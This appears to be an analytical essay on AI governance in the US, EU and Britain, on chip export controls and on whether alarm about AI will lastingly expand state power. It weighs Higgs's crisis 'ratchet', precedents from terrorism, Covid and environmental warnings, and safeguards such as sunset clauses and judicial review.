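If the federal government had succeeded in overriding state AI laws in 2025, states would have had less authority over AI, and there was no federal law to replace the ones they had passed. Such an override has become less likely. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main AI safety bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift" in what politicians find acceptable.

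### The European Union's duties and delays

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law in the table. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

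The idea of regulating general-purpose AI in the EU came before the warnings. Member governments added it to their draft of the AI Act in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT and months before the first open letter. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in September 2023, during the last months of negotiation.

There is better evidence that the warnings influenced how the EU's AI Act describes the danger. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". AI safety researchers use the same terms, and neither idea appears in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. The recital attributes these concerns to international discussions, which by then included the talks around Britain's AI summit. Recitals don't impose duties, but courts and officials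 use them to interpret the articles that do.

The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. It has postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready.

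In Europe, the duties aimed at the most powerful models took effect on time, but the rules for high-risk uses, such as algorithms that reject job applicants, were delayed. Bareis and colleagues, who fear that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms, could reasonably cite this delay, but it is weak support for their explanation. The rules for high-risk uses cover far more companies and so have more opponents, and the officials who argued for delay mostly talked about competitiveness.

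### Britain's institute without a law

Britain is the clearest case of a government that accepted the warning but gave itself almost no new power to act on it. In a speech on October 26, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement, announced an AI Safety Institute, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The institute became one of the world's best-funded government testers of AI, but no law requires companies to let it test their systems.

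The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to the news site Business Quarter.

The institute's lack of legal power became a practical problem in 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* relays the story and says Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to Parliament and pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

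Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had said it was unknown whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. On this evidence it sometimes does, at least for a while. A British law might not have solved the problem, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments will usually obey the one that can shut it down. But it would have given Anthropic a legal reason to say no to Washington, and Britain could have made access a condition of selling the model there.

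### Declarations between countries

On November 30, 2026, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between countries that Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. According to his office, it would cover human control of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain hasn't put these measures into its own law. A week before Burnham's proposal, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

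In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit. The signatories, including the United States and China, recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to keep talking and to cooperate on research.

The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, is more demanding but has far fewer supporters. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but the text still sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not.

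Over three years the warnings grew louder and real incidents occurred, yet the number of governments willing to sign fell from 28 to six. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bletchley was a summit that placed no obligations on its signatories, but it suggests that agreement about the danger does not reliably lead to agreement about duties. There has been some movement between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) links to a report that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI and agreed that safety measures were necessary, though they would still have to agree on which ones.

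### What rivalry achieved

Competition with China has produced firmer controls than fear of AI has. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT or any of the open letters. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict the exports, so officials didn't need Congress to pass a law or the public to worry about superintelligence.

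The rule of November 19, 2026, closes a gap in those controls. Chinese labs couldn't buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centers in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms.

This may slow frontier AI more than any safety measure in the table. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access completely. The first release would then come about six months late, a delay as long as the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, and each later release would fall further behind. But the institute wanted everyone to stop at once. A delay that affects only one side does little for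 safety if the other side uses the time to pull further ahead, as American officials intend to do.

Rivalry with China has been an unstable basis for controlling AI. Biden's chip rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports to most of the world, and it also covered trained models. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Less than a year later, his administration was restricting the chips that Chinese companies could rent in third countries.

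## Whether earlier alarms enlarged the state, and for how long

The US government has already reversed three of its AI measures, and the AI laws still in force are too new to show whether powers that governments take during a scare last after it ends. People who expect those powers to last have to argue from earlier alarms, as do people who think governments usually act too late.

### The argument that laws outlast panics

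Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give the fullest version of the critics' argument, and others supply parts they leave out. It has four steps:

1. Alarm makes people want something done. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think the press feeds this because fear sells. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that "AI worst case scenarios" had drawn five times as many readers as best cases.
2. Politicians respond by taking powers against whatever people fear most.
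3. The powers outlast the fear. "Panics fade, but laws linger," as New Humanist put it. Bate offers a reason: a state that acts to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe gets little feedback, so it can call its failures necessities and keep its reasons secret.
4. The powers do more harm than the danger would have done. The critics need this step too, since nobody minds that the fire service is permanent.

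Weiss-Blatt and colleagues counted AI bills to show that politicians were responding. Legislators had introduced over 90 by the middle of 2023, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. But introducing a bill takes very little effort, and the three critics concede that most governments had yet to act on the drastic proposals. They also point out that Britain chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI task force soon after he had proposed confining the most advanced AI research to a secure "island". The task force became the AI Safety Institute, which still can't compel a company to do anything.

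Two of their precedents are more serious: the internment of Japanese Americans during World War II, and the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both followed attacks that killed thousands, whereas most AI warnings are about something that hasn't happened. Internment also shows that a power can do terrible harm without lasting long. The government confined about 120,000 people, most of them citizens, and closed the last camp in 1946.

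In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end by the close of the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite this to show how drastic the remedies of frightened intellectuals can be. But no world government followed, so the example also weakens their argument by showing how easily governments can ignore such remedies.

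Lind compares the alarm over AI to the panic over Covid, but his main objection is that lawmakers regulate AI as one technology instead of as a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine and national security. That objection would hold even if every AI law expired in a year.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs wrote the best-known account of how crises enlarge government, *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He called the pattern a ratchet, after the tool that turns one way and won't turn back, and divided it into five stages:

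1. **Normality before the crisis.** Government is already growing slowly.
2. **Expansion.** A war or depression begins, and government quickly takes on more.
3. **Maturity.** The new powers stay in place while the crisis lasts.
4. **Retrenchment.** Government gives up a good deal of what it took, but not all of it.
5. **Normality after the crisis.** Slow growth resumes from a higher level.

Measuring the ratchet requires comparing the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached anyway. Suppose an index of that size starts at 100 and normally grows 2 percent a year. A crisis pushes it to 150, and after five years it is back down to 120. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet is about 9 percent rather than 20. The gap also has to last. If government then grew 1 percent a year instead of 2, it would return to its old path in eight or nine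 years, and the crisis would have had no permanent effect on its size.

Higgs cared more about the scope of government's authority than about its budget. Hiring more soldiers increases spending on an existing function, but drafting them gives the government a new power over people's lives. He thought officials in a crisis favor commands partly because commands hide costs. A draftee who serves for low pay bears a cost that would otherwise appear in the budget, where it might turn taxpayers against the war. AI rules could hide costs in the same way. A law that makes companies test their models costs the treasury almost nothing, so a large, lasting expansion of government authority over AI might never appear in figures for public spending.

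Government does not shrink all the way back, partly because agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, but Higgs thought changes in belief mattered more. People who live under controls find that elections still take place and that the direst predictions were wrong, so they stop objecting. Meanwhile officials get better at running the controls, and nobody learns how to manage without them.

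Higgs was writing about actual wars and depressions, and he did not claim that they caused all of government's growth. In November 2001, Hanke and Higgs applied the idea to the aftermath of September 11 in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*. They wrote that opportunists were already exploiting the emergency and that emergency changes often become permanent.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden built a large state without fighting in either world war. In a discussion on Econlib (2014), one participant replied that Sweden still went through the crises of the war years, and that its government shrank only partly after World War II. Another noted that Americans adopted the income tax amendment just before World War I, which suggests that some of the growth attributed to the war had already begun.

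### What the statistical tests found

Tests of the ratchet reach different results depending on which crises they include and whether they measure spending or regulation.

The American spending record offers weaker support than it first appears to. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Once he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's budget to resemble the last, only those of World War I and the Depression were clear. Both coincided with a general acceleration in federal spending early in the 20th century, and Holcombe thought this acceleration was what needed explaining.

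Ordinary recessions also seem to leave government spending higher. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2001) found that in rich countries from 1975 to 1998, spending rose as a share of GDP during recessions and only partly fell back during recoveries. This added about 2 percent of GDP to spending in the long run.

Growth in regulation is a better comparison for AI than growth in government's size. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, covered all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on government's size. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, examined economic crises in 69 countries and found that government and regulation grew more when the left was in power. Some of the new policies tended to remain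 in place whoever governed next.

Other economists found little or no such effect. In *Crises and Government*, Young and Bologna (2016) studied financial and economic crises in 70 countries and mostly found no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over the next ten years. They also found that countries with more years in crisis had weaker legal systems and property rights, a different kind of damage from the one Higgs described. Fidrmuc and Mayes found little evidence that crises in general lead to economic reform.

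These results may differ because people blame different parties for different crises. Voters tend to blame a war on the enemy and high inflation on their own government, so a war would make them want more government and inflation would make them want less. If this guess is right, a disaster caused by a company's AI would probably expand regulation more than one caused by the military's.

### Terrorism and Covid

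The best-known evidence that warnings help those in power comes from the sociologist Robb Willer. In 2004 he compared Gallup polls with the timing of 26 US government warnings of a terrorist threat since early 2001. On average, a warning raised President George W. Bush's approval by 2.75 points the following week. It even raised approval of his handling of the economy. Willer couldn't establish how long the effect lasted.

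Approval can probably help a president get more legal authority from Congress, but it does not itself confer any. The bigger difference from AI is that Bush's own government issued the terror warnings, while most AI warnings come from people outside government who complain that the government is doing too little. Trump also calls the AI warnings a hoax. It is hard to see how he could gain from them as Bush did from the terror warnings.

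Research on civil liberties comes closer to supporting the critics' claim. In experiments described in Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister's *Democracy at Risk* (2009), some people read about the threat of terrorism and others about better times. Reading about terrorism made people less tolerant and more drawn to strong leaders. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans soon after September 11 and found that those who felt more threatened were more willing to trade liberty for security. People who distrusted the government were much less willing, even when they felt threatened. Only about a third of American voters are confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly, so fear of AI may gain officials less public support for new powers than fear of terrorism did.

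The table shows what became of several powers that governments took after attacks and during the pandemic.

| Power | Began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Patriot Act provisions with an expiry date | October 2001 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in March 2020 |
| US national emergency over terrorism | September 2001 | Presidents renewed it every year for more than two decades |
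| France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks | November 2015 | Ended in November 2017, after parliament moved several of its powers into ordinary law |
| Most temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | Expired by March 2022 |
| US national emergency over Covid | March 2020 | Ended in April 2023 |
| Hungary's Covid rule by decree | March 2020 | Ended in 2022, when the government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine |

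Higgs's ratchet describes the terrorism powers well, but it mostly doesn't fit the Covid powers. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted 112 countries that declared emergencies during the pandemic, and what happened next in Hungary was not typical. In the United States, at least 26 states had passed laws by September 2021 that permanently reduced the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. Bate and Lind could therefore have chosen a stronger precedent.

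Lockdowns probably ended sooner than surveillance powers because they burdened nearly everyone, while surveillance mostly burdened people who didn't know about it. Infections also fell visibly, but no statistic could show that terrorism was over. AI rules look more like the terrorism powers in both respects, since they directly burden a few companies and nobody will be able to announce that the danger from AI has passed.

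An expiry date on an emergency law can also mislead, because governments often use older powers. England's lockdowns rested mainly on a 1984 public health law, which Parliament had strengthened in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. Those powers went largely unnoticed for 12 years. American officials also used older powers when they applied export controls to Anthropic.

None of the powers in the table followed a forecast alone. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, and governments mostly responded with plans and stockpiles. The swine flu scare of 1976 comes closer to a case of government acting on a forecast alone. After an outbreak at an Army base in which one soldier died, experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the federal government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The pandemic never came, some people developed a paralyzing nerve disorder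 after vaccination, and officials stopped the program in December. The episode supports the complaint about rushed decisions, but the program ended within a year.

### Five scientific warnings

Scientists have often warned of harm that few people could yet see. The table gives the time between a prominent early warning and a major binding measure.

| Warning | Authority that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
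| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Conditions on US research grants, 1976 | 2 years |
| Damage to the ozone layer, 1974 | US ban on most aerosol uses, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4 and 13 years |
| Climate change, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol limits for rich countries, in force 2005 | 17 years |
| Asbestos dust, 1898 | British factory rules, 1931 | 33 years |
| Leaded gasoline, 1925 | US limits on lead, 1973 | 48 years |

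**Recombinant DNA** is the closest parallel to AI, because the researchers themselves gave the warning before anyone had been hurt. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists largely complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976.

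The guidelines bound only researchers who took public money, though companies generally followed them too. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject over the next two years and passed none. As researchers gained experience without accidents, the NIH repeatedly relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments faced few restrictions. The guidelines still exist, so rules can last while becoming less burdensome, a possibility that the phrase "laws linger" leaves out.

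This worked partly because one agency funded much of the research, and partly because scientists could test the feared organisms in secure laboratories and learn that most were harmless. Private investors fund frontier AI, and researchers can't yet learn as much from testing it.

Governments took longer to act on **ozone**. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Americans soon bought fewer aerosols, and a domestic ban was fairly easy because other propellants were available. An international treaty was harder to reach. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, had come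 to support international limits as it worked on substitutes, which fits Bruce Yandle's argument that companies often back regulation they can profit from. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

The Montreal Protocol has grown a great deal since countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs. They later agreed to end it, and in 2016 they added chemicals that warm the climate but barely affect ozone. Governments made that extension openly, by an amendment that each country could refuse to ratify, though a critic could call it mission creep. The ozone layer is recovering, and the protocol seems to have kept its authority because it worked.

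**Climate change** drew the weakest response, although its warning was the most famous. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun. A few countries acted early, including Finland, which taxed carbon in 1990. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and has twice joined and left the 2015 Paris Agreement. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60 percent higher than in 1990. The scientists were as credible as those who warned about ozone, but fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap replacement.

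In these cases, the cost of the remedy seems to have mattered more than how frightening the warning was. Pausing some experiments cost little, and replacing spray-can propellants did not cost much more. Slowing frontier AI would be expensive for companies now worth trillions of dollars together, which suggests a slow response. Asking them to publish safety plans costs little, and governments have already done so.

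### Late lessons and false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects evidence that governments act too late. Its more than 30 case studies include asbestos and leaded gasoline. In many of them, somebody noticed the harm early, but officials waited for proof while industry disputed the evidence. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

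In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted on a false alarm. They concluded that the critics were right about only four: swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a disease of American corn. In many of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or regulators had never acted.

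Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases, but the share of all warnings that are false may be higher than 5 percent. They counted only warnings that governments had acted on, which excluded wrong warnings that everybody ignored, and they were strict about what counted as false. Still, the finding is some evidence against treating history as a string of needless panics.

Saccharin, however, supports the critics who say that laws linger. Congress required a cancer warning on products containing it in 1977, after studies in rats, and repealed the requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the risk didn't apply to people. The rule lasted 23 years, though it only required a label.

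Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto studied a similar problem in foreign policy in *Warning about War* (2020). Diplomats and analysts often complain of a "warning-response gap", in which governments are warned of a war or massacre and fail to prevent it. In January 1994, for instance, Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, reported that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsis. His superiors forbade him to seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April.

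Meyer and his co-authors think hindsight makes this gap look wider than it is, because after a disaster people remember the one report that was right and forget how vague it was or how many others competed with it. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on whether officials trust the source, whether the warning tells them what they could do, and whether it fits what they already believe. By those tests, Amazon's tip about the jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 was more persuasive to Trump's officials than any prediction of extinction.

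### Choosing the cases

Both sides pick their examples after seeing how things turned out. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. It compares that forecast with a Covid death toll of 7 million, which counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The forecaster was therefore roughly right about the scale, which makes the paper's list of failed warnings not very reliable.

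The European Environment Agency had the opposite problem. It went looking for late lessons, so it mostly found warnings that had been correct.

The choice of which warnings to study can mislead readers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts issue 100 serious warnings, 25 of which are correct, and governments act on 10 of the correct ones and 10 of the false ones. A critic could write a book about only the 10 false alarms that enlarged the state, and a campaigner could write one about only the 15 true warnings that governments ignored. Readers of either book wouldn't learn that governments acted on 40 percent of the true warnings and 13 percent of the false ones, which is imperfect but much better than chance. To find the real rates, a researcher would have to list warnings as people make them and follow every one, including those that are later forgotten.

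Using the terrorism powers as evidence also introduces selection bias. People remember the Patriot Act because it lasted, while few remember short-lived measures such as Italy's block on ChatGPT, which was imposed over privacy in 2023 and lifted after about a month.

### What a ratchet in AI policy would look like

Higgs's model could eventually be tested on AI policy. For it to hold, government would have to gain a power because of the alarm, and that power would have to remain greater after the alarm faded than it would have been anyway. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected in 2024 that the alarm would fade as people got used to the technology, but public concern was high again in 2026. Since the alarm hasn't faded, nobody can yet say that an AI law has outlasted it.

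Some signs would be visible earlier:

- Officials use a power for something other than the danger that justified it, for example by using a law on dangerous models to police a chatbot's politics.
- Legislators renew a power without asking what it has prevented.
- An agency keeps a duty after tests or experience show that it isn't needed, where the NIH relaxed its own.
- Companies and courts come to treat an emergency arrangement as normal. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models, which outlasted the controls it was meant to end, is a small candidate.

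The last sign matches Higgs's idea that habits and beliefs keep a government power in place. It is also the hardest to observe when the terms are secret, as they are for the White House's testing framework.

A fair test of whether warnings about AI enlarged the state would compare AI with another fast-growing technology that frightened people less, or compare places where the warnings were more and less prominent. Counting new rules would not be enough, because governments would probably regulate such an important technology even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Rivalry between the United States and China complicates the comparison, since each government can see the other's new measures as a new crisis. That could keep government powers growing after people in both countries had stopped worrying about rogue AI.

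### Safeguards against lasting powers

New Humanist calls for protecting three safeguards: public input, judicial review and expiry clauses. It notes that the EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no fixed expiry date. It does not oppose action against AI risks, and it warns that industry lobbying could leave the rules too weak. Governments have used most of these safeguards before, with mixed results.

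**Sunset clauses** end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. They don't always make powers temporary, as Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring provisions permanent when they first came up for renewal. But the need to renew the rest gave members a chance to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. An expiry date probably helps most when legislators know how the law has been used before they vote. A law on AI could require an independent report, a few months before each vote, on how officials had used their powers and what the powers had achieved.

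Expiry dates can also end rules that most legislators want to keep. American security standards for chemical plants, meant to keep terrorists from getting dangerous materials, lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but a single senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. Anyone who thinks AI is getting more dangerous has reason to fear that AI rules with expiry dates could lapse the same way.

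**Narrow mandates** limit what a power can be used for, but they depend heavily on wording. One Patriot Act provision let investigators demand records that were "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry, and the government argued, and a secret court agreed, that this covered nearly everybody's phone records. The ban on AI with "precursor characteristics" that Sanders and Casar proposed is open to a similarly broad reading. Lieu's kill switch bill is narrower because it lists specific triggers, but the list may not include a new danger.

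**Judicial review** lets a court cancel an order that exceeds the law. Courts quickly struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Review failed in 1944, when the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast because judges were unwilling to question the military in wartime. It also does little against an order that lasts only 18 days or a threat that officials never carry out.

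New Humanist warns that in a future panic, AI experts could dismiss all such protections as luxuries because extinction can't be reversed. That would be a strong objection to a rule requiring months of hearings before anybody could stop a dangerous model, but it is a weak one to a rule that lets officials act at once and makes them justify themselves afterward. In urgent disputes, American federal judges can already issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. An emergency order against an AI model could work the same way, without delaying officials who were right about the danger.
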